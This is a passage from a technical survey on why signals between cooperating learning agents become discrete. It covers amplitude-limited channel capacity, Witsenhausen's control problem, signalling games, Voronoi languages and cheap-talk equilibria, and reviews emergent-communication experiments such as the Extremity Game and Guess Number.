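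| A | Best messages | Share of inner messages | Capacity (bits) | Rate with one message fewer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0, ±1.8 | 7% | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| 2.5 | 0, ±2.5 | 24% | 1.118 | 0.975 |
| 2.907 | 0, ±2.907 | 28% | 1.245 | 0.993 |
| 3.5 | ±0.93, ±3.5 | 37% | 1.409 | 1.388 |
| 3.9 | ±1.17, ±3.9 | 41% | 1.512 | 1.456 |

If DIAL's usable range of about 10 were a hard limit, noise with a standard deviation of 2 would give A = 2.5, where the best code has three messages and carries 1.12 bits.

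The sender always uses the two ends of the range, −A and A, and new messages start in the middle. As A passes 1.666, the sender begins to use 0, very rarely at first. At 2.907, the message at 0 splits into two, which move apart as A grows. Barletta and Dytso proved that the number of messages changes by at most one at a time, and only through a change at 0. They did not rule out that the number sometimes falls as the range grows.

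Just past the threshold where a new message becomes optimal, a sender that ignores it loses very little information. Liu and colleagues showed that the loss grows with the square of the distance past the threshold. At A = 3, a fourth message adds only 0.04% to the rate. Trained agents maximise reward, but if we assume that they also maximise information, they would have almost no incentive to form a new cluster until the range was well past the threshold.

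For larger ranges, the exact number of messages is unknown. Dytso and colleagues gave the first firm upper bound, which grows as A², and a lower bound of √(1 + 2A²/πe). At A = 4 these bounds allow 3 to 716 messages, and the true number is 4. They conjectured that the number grows in proportion to A. Wang, Barletta and Dytso (2025) disproved this in *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support* by proving a lower bound that grows as A√(log A). The new bound exceeds the older one only when A reaches around 300,000, so it matters more for the theory than for any channel that agents are likely to use.

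Numerical studies had suggested other rates, including A^(4/3), for which Abbott and Machta (2017) gave a physical argument in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*. In *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel* (2026), Barletta and Dytso suggest that such studies disagree because they stop at different tolerances. The number of messages a code needs to come within 1/A of capacity grows only as A√(log A), regardless of how many the exact optimum needs.

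A finite number of messages can therefore be large. At A = 100 the lower bound is 49 messages, which could easily look like a continuum in a plot of a trained agent's outputs. Abbott and Machta point out that optimal codes become continuous as the effective noise goes to zero, for instance when the sender repeats its message. If the sender sends a message four times and the receiver averages the copies, the noise halves, so a channel with A = 1.5, where two messages are best, acts like one with A = 3, where four are best.

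### Messages made of several numbers

Agents usually send vectors, and whether the best vector signals are discrete depends on the shape of the limit on them. Suppose the sender may use any vector of length at most A, and the noise is equally strong in every direction. Rotating all the messages together then doesn't change how much information gets through, so a rotated copy of the best distribution is just as good as the original. Since the best distribution is unique, it must be the same in every direction, and so it can't consist of a few separate points.

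When messages have more than one dimension, the optimum can be discrete in their length but not their direction. *The Capacity of the Amplitude-Constrained Vector Gaussian Channel* (Favano, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021) describes the optimum as a finite set of concentric spheres, with messages spread evenly over each. When the range is small compared with the noise, there is a single sphere, whose radius A is the maximum length allowed. In one dimension this sphere is the two points −A and A, so Smith's points are the one-dimensional case of the same result. In two dimensions, Liu and colleagues found that as the range grows, the single circle first gains a point at its centre, which then becomes a second, smaller circle.

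Limiting each coordinate separately gives a different answer. If every coordinate must lie between −A and A and has its own independent noise, the problem splits into one-dimensional problems with Smith's solution. Below A ≈ 1.666, the best messages are the corners of a cube, which form a binary code. This suggests that squashing each coordinate of a message separately favours binary codes, while limiting only the length of the whole vector lets agents send any direction.

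### When a scaled copy is best

If a limit on average power, E[X²] ≤ P, replaces the bounded range, very large messages are allowed as long as they are rare. The distribution that carries the most information is then Gaussian, with no clusters, even though the noise is the same. Dytso and colleagues show that the optimum is discrete again when both limits apply. In these capacity problems, the discreteness therefore comes from the bounded range.

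Capacity, though, says nothing about what the receiver does with the information. Goblick considered a complete task in 1965. The sender observes a number S from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² and the receiver has to estimate it with the smallest mean squared error. Goblick's solution is to send a scaled copy, X = S√P/σ. The receiver scales Y back down, and the error is

D = σ² / (1 + P/N)

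where N is the variance of the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio P/N of 15, the error is 1/16 of the source variance, or 0.0625σ².

No other scheme can do better. The capacity at this signal-to-noise ratio is ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits per message. Reproducing a Gaussian source with error D takes at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, so with 2 bits, D must be at least σ²/16. The scaled copy reaches this limit one message at a time, without any code.

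Here, a sender that discretises its messages one at a time always has a larger error than one that sends the scaled copy. Two bits are exactly enough to name one of four levels, and the best four-level quantiser for a Gaussian source rounds S to ±0.45σ or ±1.51σ. Its error is 0.1175σ², nearly twice that of the scaled copy, even if every symbol arrives correctly. Over the noisy channel, with the same power and a receiver that picks the nearest level, mistakes raise the error to about 0.15σ². Eight levels would reduce the rounding error to 0.035σ², but they need up to three bits, which the channel can't reliably carry.

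The loss can vanish if the sender groups many observations and quantises them together. Bross, Lapidoth and Tinguely studied mixtures in which the sender adds a scaled copy of the source to a quantised version, in *Superimposed Coded and Uncoded Transmissions of a Gaussian Source*. Mixtures in any proportion approach the optimal error, but only as the block length goes to infinity. Agents that exchange one vector per time step are far from that limit.

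Goblick's result requires the source, the channel, the limit on messages and the measure of error to match. *Matched Multiuser Gaussian Source-Channel Communications via Uncoded Schemes* (2015) credits the general conditions to Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003). One condition uses the same function i(x) as Smith's proof. For uncoded transmission to be optimal, the amount that sending x counts against the limit must equal i(x), up to a scale and an added constant, for every message in use. With Gaussian messages and Gaussian noise, i(x) is a constant plus a multiple of x², so a limit on average power meets this condition exactly. If messages are instead limited to a bounded range, those inside it don't count against the limit at all, so i(x) would have to be constant wherever the sender puts its messages, which is possible at only finitely many points.

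According to *Joint Source-Channel Coding with Time-Varying Channel and Side-Information* (2013), sending a scaled copy of the source remains optimal when the strength of the channel varies, but not when the receiver already has steady side information about the source. In that case, the sender wastes power on what the receiver could have worked out.

### Two controllers and a staircase

Witsenhausen's problem, from 1968, is closer to the situation of cooperating agents, because the same two agents share a cost and have to choose their rules together. A random quantity X₀ has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The first controller sees it exactly and shifts it by U₁, so that it becomes X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second sees X₁ with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and subtracts U₂, which leaves X₂ = X₁ − U₂. The cost is

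J = k² E[U₁²] + E[X₂²]

The first controller has complete information but is penalized for each move, while the second can move without penalty but doesn't know the exact value of X₁. The first cannot send a separate message, so it can inform the second only through the value of X₁ it leaves.

Witsenhausen showed that linear rules need not be best with two controllers. Control theorists had expected them to be, since they are best for one controller with Gaussian noise and squared costs. The standard benchmark has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller cancels X₀ completely, the cost is k²σ² = 1. If it does nothing, the cost is the second controller's error, 25/26, or about 0.9615. The best linear rule is only slightly better, with a cost of 0.96, found by minimising the formula in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Wu and Verdú, 2011). *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's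 Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) lists 0.961852 for the best linear rule, which must be slightly too high because doing nothing costs less.

Witsenhausen instead moved every positive X₀ to 5 and every negative one to −5, so the second controller only has to tell two widely separated values apart. This lowers the cost to 0.4043, nearly all of which comes from the first controller's moves. Later rules divide the line into more steps, which shortens the moves. The step counts in the table cover only the positive half of the line, so a step that straddles zero counts as half.

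| Rule for the first controller | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| One flat step | 0.404253 |
| Two flat steps | 0.192561 |
| Two and a half sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| Four sloped steps | 0.16692319 |
| Five sloped steps | 0.16692291 |

Mehmetoglu and colleagues added a fifth step, which lowered the cost by less than a millionth. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) mentions a comparison in which seven steps did best. The exact number of steps evidently has almost no effect on the cost.

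Some researchers found the staircase without imposing it. Karlsson, Gattami and colleagues (2011), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, assumed no particular shape for either controller's rule. They allowed the first controller 12,801 closely spaced values, optimised the two rules in turn, and still arrived at three or four clear steps, each slightly sloped. The earlier solution with two and a half steps came from a neural network with one hidden layer, and its steps also sloped.

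A slightly sloped step always performs better than a flat one. If the first controller tilts a flat step so that X₁ follows X₀ a little, its moves become shorter, which reduces the penalty on them in proportion to the slope. The second controller becomes less certain of X₁, but the penalty for that grows with the square of the slope. When the steps are far apart, the best slope is about k²/(1 + k²), which is 0.04 in the benchmark.

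Let f be the rule that turns X₀ into X₁. Wu and Verdú proved that an exactly optimal f has no flat steps. They showed that for such an f, some analytic function h recovers the original value, h(f(x)) = x. So f can't send two values of X₀ to the same X₁, because h would have to return both. Therefore f is strictly increasing, and X₁ has a smooth density, so no single value occurs with positive probability.

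Straight sloped steps are not optimal either. They would make h linear on some interval, and an analytic function that is linear on an interval is linear everywhere, so f could not have steps. This property of analytic functions, which forces Smith's messages onto separate points, rules out separate points here. Mehmetoglu and colleagues present the straightness of their steps as a finding, but their method allowed only straight pieces.

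In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) found, for each σ, the value of k above which a linear rule is optimal. If σ is at most ½, linear rules are optimal for every k. At σ = 5, the boundary is k ≈ 1.98, so the benchmark, at k = 0.2, is well inside the nonlinear region. In that region, the ratio f(x)/x has no limit as x grows, and no formula from a very wide class, which includes every staircase with finitely many straight pieces, can describe the optimal rule exactly.

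Even where flat steps are not exactly optimal, Wu and Verdú note that they can come as close to the optimal cost as one likes. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2017), in *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies*, prove this for a large class of team problems. They round what each agent observes and does to a finite grid, and show that the best rules on the grid approach the optimal cost as the grid becomes finer. This guarantees that good discrete rules exist, but it isn't evidence of pressure towards a small number of symbols, since a fine enough grid can also come close to Goblick's scaled copy, where discretising has no advantage.

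Witsenhausen's problem doesn't bound the range, so something else must favour the steps. The second controller tries to match X₁, which the first controller chose, rather than the original X₀, so the first can help by choosing values that are easy to guess. Karlsson and colleagues point out that a small change turns the problem into Goblick's, where the second controller has to estimate X₀ and a limit on power replaces the cost of moving. Linear rules are then optimal. Lu and Li cite a supporting result by Bansal and Başar that linear rules remain optimal in a family of such problems whenever the cost contains no product of the two agents' decisions.

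It is less clear whether steps also help when more than two controllers act in turn. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) studies a chain in which each controller after the first sees only a noisy version of the state its predecessor left. It proves that, for a chain of any fixed length, the advantage of linear signalling over no signalling vanishes as the initial variance grows. But its example of a two-point rule that beats linear signalling has only two stages, like Witsenhausen's problem, so it does not show that steps help in longer chains.

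### How confusion limits a vocabulary

In *An Error Limit for the Evolution of Language*, Nowak, Krakauer and Dress (1999) asked how many signals a population should use if listeners confuse similar ones. They assumed from the start that the signals were distinct, with one for each object worth naming. They compared the payoffs of different languages and did not train any agents.

A simple case conveys the argument. Let every pair of different signals have similarity s, and let a listener hear the right one, out of n, with probability 1/(1 + (n − 1)s). If each correctly named object is worth 1, the total payoff is

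F = n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

With s = 0.2, five signals earn 2.8 and twenty earn 4.2, but no number of signals can earn more than 1/s = 5.

If the objects differ in value, a larger vocabulary can lower the payoff. With s = 0.5 and two objects worth 1 each, the listener is right two thirds of the time, for a payoff of 1.33. Adding a signal for an object worth only 0.1 lowers the listener's accuracy to one half for all three objects, and the payoff drops to 1.05. Nowak and colleagues concluded that the best simple language has signals for only a few valuable things. A language can exceed the limit by combining signals into words, because two words that differ in several sounds are harder to confuse.

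The model assumed discrete signals, so this argument supports having few signals but doesn't explain why they are discrete. The argument also requires the signals to share a limited space of sounds. If speakers could always find a new sound far from all the others, s would stay near zero and the limit would disappear.

### Which assumptions do the work

The bounded range matters even when the sender observes a continuous quantity and the receiver has to estimate it. Suppose S is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the receiver estimates S by multiplying the signal it receives by the best constant. With A = 1, sending a scaled copy of S gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Sending only the sign of S, as −1 or 1, reduces the error to 0.208, and sending 4S, cut off at −1 and 1, reduces it to 0.203. This last code sends −1 or 1 three quarters of the time, and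 intermediate values only when S is close to zero. Shibata's signals on the ring had much the same form, though the idea that they had it for the same reason is an inference.

With A = 5, the scaled copy becomes the better option, with an error of 0.036. A code with two messages can't get below 1/12, or about 0.083, even without noise. With a bounded range, few messages therefore work better only when the range is small compared with the noise.

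The source and the measure of error matter just as much. Goblick's scaled copy is optimal because a Gaussian source and squared error suit a power limit. With another source it may not be optimal, but the best code might still not be discrete. Squared error also falls with every improvement in the receiver's estimate, however small. In the game that rewards only entering the right room, the sender can merge all the targets in a room into one signal without reducing the reward. Witsenhausen's objective makes merging beneficial, because the second controller has to match whatever the first one produced.

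Capacity results are a limited guide to agents that send only one or two messages before acting, because getting close to capacity with few errors takes long coded sequences. At A = 1.666, where two messages still carry the most information, a receiver that decides from a single message mistakes one for the other about 5% of the time. The messages that maximise the agents' reward may not be the ones that maximise information.

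A search may also miss the optimum. Karlsson and colleagues gradually lowered k from 3, and steps appeared in their solution only when k reached 0.4 to 0.6. According to Lu and Li's formula, linear rules had already stopped being optimal at k = 1.98. Between those values, the gain from a nonlinear rule may have been too small to detect, or the search may have stayed at a local optimum. Reinforcement learning and gradients passed through a channel could miss an optimum in the same way, and they provide noisier information about which direction is better.

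Smith's theorem does not strictly cover either experiment in which noise produced binary signals. Shibata's noise was uniform, and Liu and colleagues note that with uniform noise the best input can be discrete or continuous. DIAL's sender has no hard amplitude limit, only a range beyond which its gradient fades. A direct test would give agents a hard amplitude limit A and Gaussian noise, reward them for conveying as much as possible, and count the clusters in their signals as A passes 1.67, 2.91 and 4.02.

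## The Extremity Game: messages that cluster without noise

In DIAL and on Shibata's ring, noise and a limited range pushed the messages to two extremes. *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals* (Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2020) used neither. Its sender emitted two real numbers, which could take any value and reached the receiver exactly as sent, and gradients passed through the channel during training. The messages still clustered after training, in most settings with a separate region for each thing the sender had to convey. Since the channel can't explain the clusters, we have to look for an explanation in the task.

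### Ten ways to pick an object

Lan and colleagues call their setting a function game. One round goes as follows.

1. The program draws a set of objects, called the context, and a function that picks one object out of any such set, for instance "the biggest".
2. The sender sees the context and the function, and emits a message.
3. The receiver sees the message and a context of its own, and produces an object.
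4. The round succeeds if this is the object that the function picks out of the receiver's context.

In the version they tested, the Extremity Game, each object has five numerical properties, which one can think of as size, darkness and so on. Each of the ten functions picks the object with either the largest or the smallest value of one property.

The receiver's context contained either the sender's objects in a different order (shared) or entirely different objects (non-shared). In the non-shared case, a description of the sender's target would be useless, so the sender had to convey the function. Strict contexts had ten objects, each the extreme case for exactly one function. The other contexts had five, ten or fifteen objects without this constraint, so one object could be both the biggest and the darkest, and another could be extreme in no respect.

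The sender and receiver are small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the channel between them is a layer two units wide. The sender's input is the properties of all the objects plus a one-hot vector indicating the function, which comes to sixty numbers when there are ten objects. The receiver outputs five numbers, its estimate of the right object's properties, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true values. Lan and colleagues trained the pair for 5,000 steps and repeated this 20 times in each of eight settings. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right object than to any other object in the receiver's context.

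### Clusters, and what the receiver made of them

To measure clustering, they collected the trained sender's messages for 100 contexts, each paired with all ten functions. A standard algorithm grouped these messages by density, treating points within 0.5 of each other as neighbours. They labelled each group with the function used for most of its messages and computed an F1 score, which is 1 if every message's label matches its function.

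| Contexts | Objects | Receiver's objects | Clustering (F1) | Accuracy | Accuracy with averaged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | Same | 1.00 | 63.8% | 63.4% |
| Strict | 10 | Different | 0.90 | 60.2% | 55.4% |
| Non-strict | 5 | Same | 0.99 | 49.4% | 46.9% |
| Non-strict | 5 | Different | 0.54 | 43.6% | 29.4% |
| Non-strict | 10 | Same | 1.00 | 33.1% | 32.6% |
| Non-strict | 10 | Different | 0.99 | 31.9% | 31.5% |
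| Non-strict | 15 | Same | 1.00 | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Non-strict | 15 | Different | 1.00 | 28.0% | 27.9% |

Six of the eight clustering scores are at least 0.99. A score this high means that messages for different functions rarely mix. It does not mean that there are exactly ten clusters, because the score would not fall if one function had two clusters of its own.

Accuracy is much lower than the clustering scores might suggest, though well above chance, which is 20% with five objects, 10% with ten and 6.7% with fifteen. With fifteen objects, the messages identify the function almost perfectly, and the function is all the receiver needs from them. Most of the errors therefore probably arise when the receiver's small network searches the fifteen objects for the extreme one and tries to reproduce its properties.

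The last column comes from a test of whether small differences between messages in the same cluster mattered to the receiver. Lan and colleagues averaged ten messages from a cluster and gave the receiver the result, a message the sender had never produced. In five of the eight settings, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The receiver was evidently responding to the cluster and using almost none of the variation within it.

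The setting with a clustering score of 0.54 is different, because averaging lowered accuracy there by 14 points. If a group contained messages for several functions, averaging them would blur distinctions the receiver had been using. So the agents' code may have been more orderly than the algorithm found. The fixed radius of 0.5 is poorly suited to a channel without a fixed scale, since two groups of messages may count as one when the sender's numbers are small.

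Lan and colleagues also tested messages between clusters. They took one message for each of two functions, moved in small steps along the straight line through both, and gave the receiver the message at each step. Its answers stayed with one function for a while and then changed over a short distance, especially on the side facing the other cluster. This resembles categorical perception, in which people more easily tell two speech sounds apart when the sounds fall on opposite sides of a category boundary. The experiment located the boundaries but did not test whether the receiver discriminates better across them. Some of the sharpness of the change may also come from the scoring, because a gradual change in the receiver's output can abruptly change which object is closest.

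The arrangement of the clusters did not reflect the structure of the functions. The ten functions combine five properties with two directions, so a two-dimensional message could encode the property on one axis and the direction on the other. In such a code, the message for "biggest" minus the one for "smallest" plus the one for "lightest" should give the message for "darkest". When the receiver got messages constructed in this way, its accuracy fell by about 24 points or more, to between 4% and 17%. Lan and colleagues then trained another network to predict the fourth message from the other three by whatever rule it could find, and tested it on a property they had left out of its training. The receiver did no better with these messages, with accuracies between 2% and 15%. Several of these figures are below chance, possibly because the constructed messages landed in another function's cluster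 and the receiver confidently chose a wrong object.

### Is the discreteness inherited?

The sender receives a one-hot vector with ten possible values that specifies which function to convey. If that were its only input, its messages would be discrete even before training because the input is discrete, so their discreteness would not count as spontaneous.

The actual sender also sees the context, which varies continuously. Before training, its messages did not form separate groups. Training made messages for the same function nearly identical, whatever objects the context contained. This supports the practical claim of Lan and colleagues that designers can get discrete messages by ordinary gradient training, without REINFORCE or Gumbel-Softmax. But the agents never had to divide a continuous range of meanings into categories. The input was already divided into ten functions, and the clusters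 may simply copy that division.

Even though the channel has no noise, the sender may drop the context because it is useless to a receiver that has different objects. Any effect the context has on the message then acts like random noise for the receiver and increases the error. The sender can remove this disturbance by learning to ignore the context, which shrinks each cluster, whereas it can't remove channel noise and has to move its signals apart. This explanation is an inference from the design. If it is right, the limited range that mattered so much in the noise experiments is unnecessary here.

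The explanation doesn't work for shared contexts, where the sender could describe the target object so that the receiver wouldn't need to search. But the target has five properties, and the channel carries only two numbers. Two real numbers can in principle encode five, for instance by interleaving their digits, but a small network is unlikely to learn that, and one of ten functions is much easier to convey. Every run used the same channel width, so its effect is unknown. With shared contexts and a channel that carried five numbers, the sender could copy the target's properties and the receiver could pass them on without error, so clusters would be stronger evidence there than the ones reported.

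A direct control would replace the finite list of functions with a continuous family. Suppose objects have only two properties, size and darkness, and each function picks the object with the highest value of

cos(α) · size + sin(α) · darkness

for some angle α. "Biggest" is then 0°, "darkest" 90°, "smallest" 180° and "lightest" 270°, and there are functions for all the angles in between. The sender would receive the sine and cosine of an angle drawn at random. In any one context, a small change in the angle usually leaves the chosen object the same, but across many contexts every change matters occasionally. If the messages formed a closed ring, the original clusters were probably copies of the one-hot input.

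One could then keep the continuous input but make the reward depend only on which of the four named functions is nearest to the angle.

| What the sender receives | What determines success | What clusters would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten functions | That function | They may copy the input |
| Any angle | The exact angle | The agents divided a continuous range unprompted |
| Any angle | The nearest of four functions | The agents learned the categories from the reward |

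Lan and colleagues ran only the design in the top row. The design in the bottom row is the Extremity Game's equivalent of a setup where the sender sees exact coordinates but the receiver only has to enter the right room.

### How many signals a finite set of acts can use

Even without such controls, we can work out what the reward alone favours. Suppose the receiver has N possible acts and sees only the message. In any code, the sender can replace all the messages that lead to the same act with a single signal without changing the receiver's acts, and so without changing the reward. N signals are therefore always enough, and a channel that carries real numbers can't improve on them. In the Extremity Game the receiver also sees a context, so we have to count rules for choosing an object rather than objects. With non-shared contexts, ten rules cover everything the sender could usefully convey.

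However, as in the game with four rooms, the reward doesn't favour clusters over a code that spreads out within each group. It takes an experiment to find out whether agents drop the unnecessary variation, as it did with the game Guess Number, where message entropy stays near the minimum the task requires.

The standard case with finitely many acts is Lewis's signalling game, which works like the game with four locations but has n equally likely states, n signals and n acts. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, describes a code by two tables of probabilities. In one, pᵢⱼ is the probability that the sender uses signal j in state i. In the other, qⱼᵢ is the probability that the receiver takes signal j to mean state i. The average payoff is

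(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ qⱼᵢ

It reaches 1 when each state has its own signal and the receiver reads every signal correctly. With three states there are six such one-to-one codes, all equally good. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) report in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that these are the only strict equilibria, meaning an agent always does worse if it alone changes its part of the code.

Agents that start elsewhere may not get there. Consider this code for three states.

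| State | Signal sent | Receiver's act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2, at random |
| 2 | A | 1 or 2, at random |
| 3 | B or C, at random | 3 |

The receiver is always right in state 3 and right half the time in the other two, for an average payoff of 2/3. Reserving C for state 2 would raise the average to 1, but both agents would have to change together. If only the sender changes, the receiver still takes C to mean state 3, and if only the receiver changes, it errs whenever the sender uses C for state 3. Huttegger and colleagues call this arrangement partial pooling.

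They review results for the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a strategy spreads faster the more its payoff exceeds the population's average. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a one-to-one code. If one of the two states is more likely, receivers in some populations end up ignoring the signals and always choosing the act for that state. With three or more states, there is always a range of starting points that doesn't lead to a one-to-one code, and typically leads to partial pooling instead.

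A population can sometimes escape this trap. Pawlowitsch proves that a code cannot be stable, even in a weak sense, if one signal is unused and the receiver never infers one of the states. In the example, it makes no difference how the sender divides its use between B and C, so C may fall out of use by chance, and the receiver may likewise drift towards always reading A as state 1. A mutant pair that uses C for state 2 can then spread. Huttegger and colleagues report that, with three states and a small rate of mutation, at least one resting point near each set of partial pooling codes becomes unstable.

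These models assume a finite set of signals, so they can't explain why signals are discrete. They do show that agents with a shared reward may end up making too few distinctions, even when making more would increase that reward. A real-valued channel always has values that the sender isn't using, which should make partial pooling easier to escape. But the gradient would still have to move the sender to one of these values, and the theorems don't cover gradient-based learning.

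### When a near miss is better than a wide one

Every wrong act in Lewis's game is equally bad. If the loss depends instead on how far the receiver's act is from the state, the number of useful signals no longer has an upper limit.

Let the state be uniform on the range from 0 to 1, let the receiver name a number, and let both lose the squared difference. With K signals, the best the sender can do is to divide the range into K intervals, and the receiver's best reply is the midpoint of the interval. For an interval of width w, the average squared error is w²/12. The state falls into that interval with probability w, so the interval contributes w³/12 to the total loss. Because w³ rises more and more steeply, the total is smallest when all the widths are equal, at 1/K each:

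loss = K · (1/K)³ / 12 = 1/(12K²)

| Signals K | Loss | Reduction from one more signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0116 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

Adding another signal always reduces the loss. If the channel carries real numbers without noise or penalty, the sender can transmit the state itself and the loss is zero, so the reward gives the agents no reason to limit the number of signals. The incentive to add signals fades quickly, though, because when the number of signals K is large, each new one reduces the loss by only about 1/(6K³). With a penalty of only 0.001 for each signal in the vocabulary, the best number would be six. Some penalty or limit of this sort is needed to explain why speakers would divide a continuous range into a few words, as languages do with colours.

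*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, working paper 2009, journal article 2011) analyzes signaling when the states have several dimensions and the words are few. The sender observes a point in a convex region, such as a square, and picks one of finitely many words. The receiver interprets the word as a point, and both lose more the further apart the two points are. Discreteness is again imposed, because the number of words is fixed in advance, and the theory is about which states will share a word.

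In an efficient language, each word has a prototype, the point that the receiver takes it to mean. The sender uses the word whose prototype is nearest to the state. A straight boundary separates the states nearer to one prototype from those nearer to another. A word covers the states on its side of all its boundaries, so its region is convex, which means that if two states share a word, so does every state on the straight line between them. Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi tessellation. The prototype must also be the receiver's best guess for the region, which is the region's average point if the loss is squared distance. Jäger and colleagues prove that an efficient language uses all its words and that choosing words at random never helps. They also show that the game's strict equilibria are exactly the languages of this form that use every word.

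For two words and states between 0 and 1, the two conditions allow only one solution. If the boundary is at k, the prototypes are at k/2 and (1 + k)/2. The boundary must be halfway between them, so k = ½(½ + k), which gives k = ½. The loss is 1/48, which matches the formula for K = 2.

In a square, two words can divide the states into two rectangles, with a loss of 5/48 (about 0.104), or into two triangles, with a loss of 1/9 (about 0.111). Both languages are strict equilibria, but the one with triangles is unstable under evolution. In a rectangle with unequal sides, the better language cuts the long sides in half. But if the short side is more than about 82% of the long one, the language that cuts the short sides in half is also stable, so evolution can get stuck there. With sides of 1 and 0.9, its loss is 13% higher than the better language's. As in Lewis's game, a shared reward doesn't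 guarantee that agents find the best categories.

In simulations by Jäger and colleagues where some states are much more common than others, agents form small categories for common states and large ones for rare states. This pattern requires only a limited vocabulary and an uneven distribution of states, so it does not by itself show that the agents have discovered natural kinds.

### Conflicting interests as a source of coarse messages

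Agents can also have a reason to send coarse messages when their interests differ. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender that knows the exact state and a receiver whose action affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval contains the state.

In the usual example, the state x is uniform between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its act to equal x, while the sender wants it to equal x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Exact reports can't last, because if the receiver took them literally, the sender would add b to each one and the receiver would learn to discount them. With coarse reports, which give only an interval for x, the sender can exaggerate only by naming the next interval, and that would usually move the receiver's act too far.

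At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between them, so its preferred act, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between their midpoints. Each interval must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it. Even if the lowest interval has almost no width, N intervals take up at least 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates the limit for several biases in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. At b = 0.05, three intervals need 0.6 of the range and four would need 1.2, so three is the maximum. Their widths are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the receiver's loss is 0.016, compared with 0.009 for three equal intervals. At b = 0.1 only two intervals are possible, and at b = 0.25 or above the sender can convey nothing. The limit rises as the bias shrinks, reaching 22 at b = 0.001. With fully shared interests there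 is no limit, and the sender can disclose the exact state.

Agents with a shared reward have no bias, so bias can't be why their messages cluster. In experiments with partly conflicting rewards, coarse messages might reflect the conflict rather than the channel. Garrido-Merchán notes that even with shared interests there is an equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, so a training run can end there even when nothing is wrong with the channel.

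The limit on intervals applies to codes that have settled. A learner that never settles can convey more, so Garrido-Merchán's further claim that no architecture can exceed the limit is too strong. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let a Q-learning sender play a version of the game with 21 states and 21 messages, against a receiver that knows the sender's current policy and always gives the best reply. They prove that learning cannot settle on any of the equilibria unless the bias is very small. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one or more shared messages for the highest states. For lower states, it kept switching to the messages used for slightly higher ones, so the code never stopped changing. Both players still earned more than in the best equilibrium.

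The same simulations produced some coarseness without any conflict. A Q-learning sender explores by occasionally sending random messages, so the receiver chooses an act slightly closer to ½ than it would if every message were deliberate. For a state near 0, the sender can correct this by using the message for an even lower state. As it does this more often, the two states come to share a message, and larger groups of states form towards both ends of the range.

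These groups reduce the shared reward very little. Calvano and colleagues measure a code by how much of the possible improvement over silence it achieves, and every run ended between 98.0% and 99.7%. Under their conditions for stability, the worst stable code for 21 states gives the middle state its own message and puts the states on either side into groups of one, two, three and four. This code uses only nine messages but still achieves 98% of the possible improvement. The groups come from exploration during training, since the shared reward is highest without them. When the sender reduced its randomness very slowly, it nearly always learned to disclose the exact state.

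## Guess Number: agents that send only what the task needs

In the Extremity Game, training made the messages for each function nearly identical, whatever objects the sender saw. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) measured, in bits, how closely the information agents send matches what the task needs. In its game, Guess Number, the sender must choose one of 1,024 symbols. The game therefore imposes discreteness, and the results concern how much information agents put into the symbols.

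### The least that a sender can send

Each round starts with a random number from 0 to 255, written as eight bits. The sender sees all eight bits, while the receiver sees only the last k and has to output the whole number. With 1,024 symbols, the sender could give every number its own symbol, and the receiver could then ignore the bits it already has. The agents would earn the same full reward if the sender conveyed only the 8 − k bits that the receiver lacks.

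If k = 5 and the number is 181, which is 10110101 in binary, the receiver sees 10101 and lacks the first three bits. Eight numbers end in 10101, one for each possible beginning. They need eight different symbols, because if two shared a symbol, the receiver couldn't tell them apart and would get one wrong. Eight symbols are enough for the whole game, since the sender can reuse them for every other ending. Each symbol then occurs an eighth of the time, and the message entropy is 3 bits. If the sender used a separate symbol for every number, the entropy would be 8 bits. Other codes fall in between. For example, if the symbol depends on the first three bits and, needlessly, on the last one, the sender uses sixteen symbols and the entropy is 4 bits.

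For any k, let S be the number, R the receiver's bits and M the message. If both agents are deterministic and the receiver is always right, then

8 = H(S) ≥ H(M) ≥ H(M|R) ≥ H(S|R) = 8 − k

The first inequality holds because the number determines the message. The second holds because knowing R cannot, on average, make the message harder to predict. The third holds because, once R is known, the message must identify the number, so it must carry at least as much information as remains unknown about the number. The missing bits are random, so that amount is 8 − k bits.

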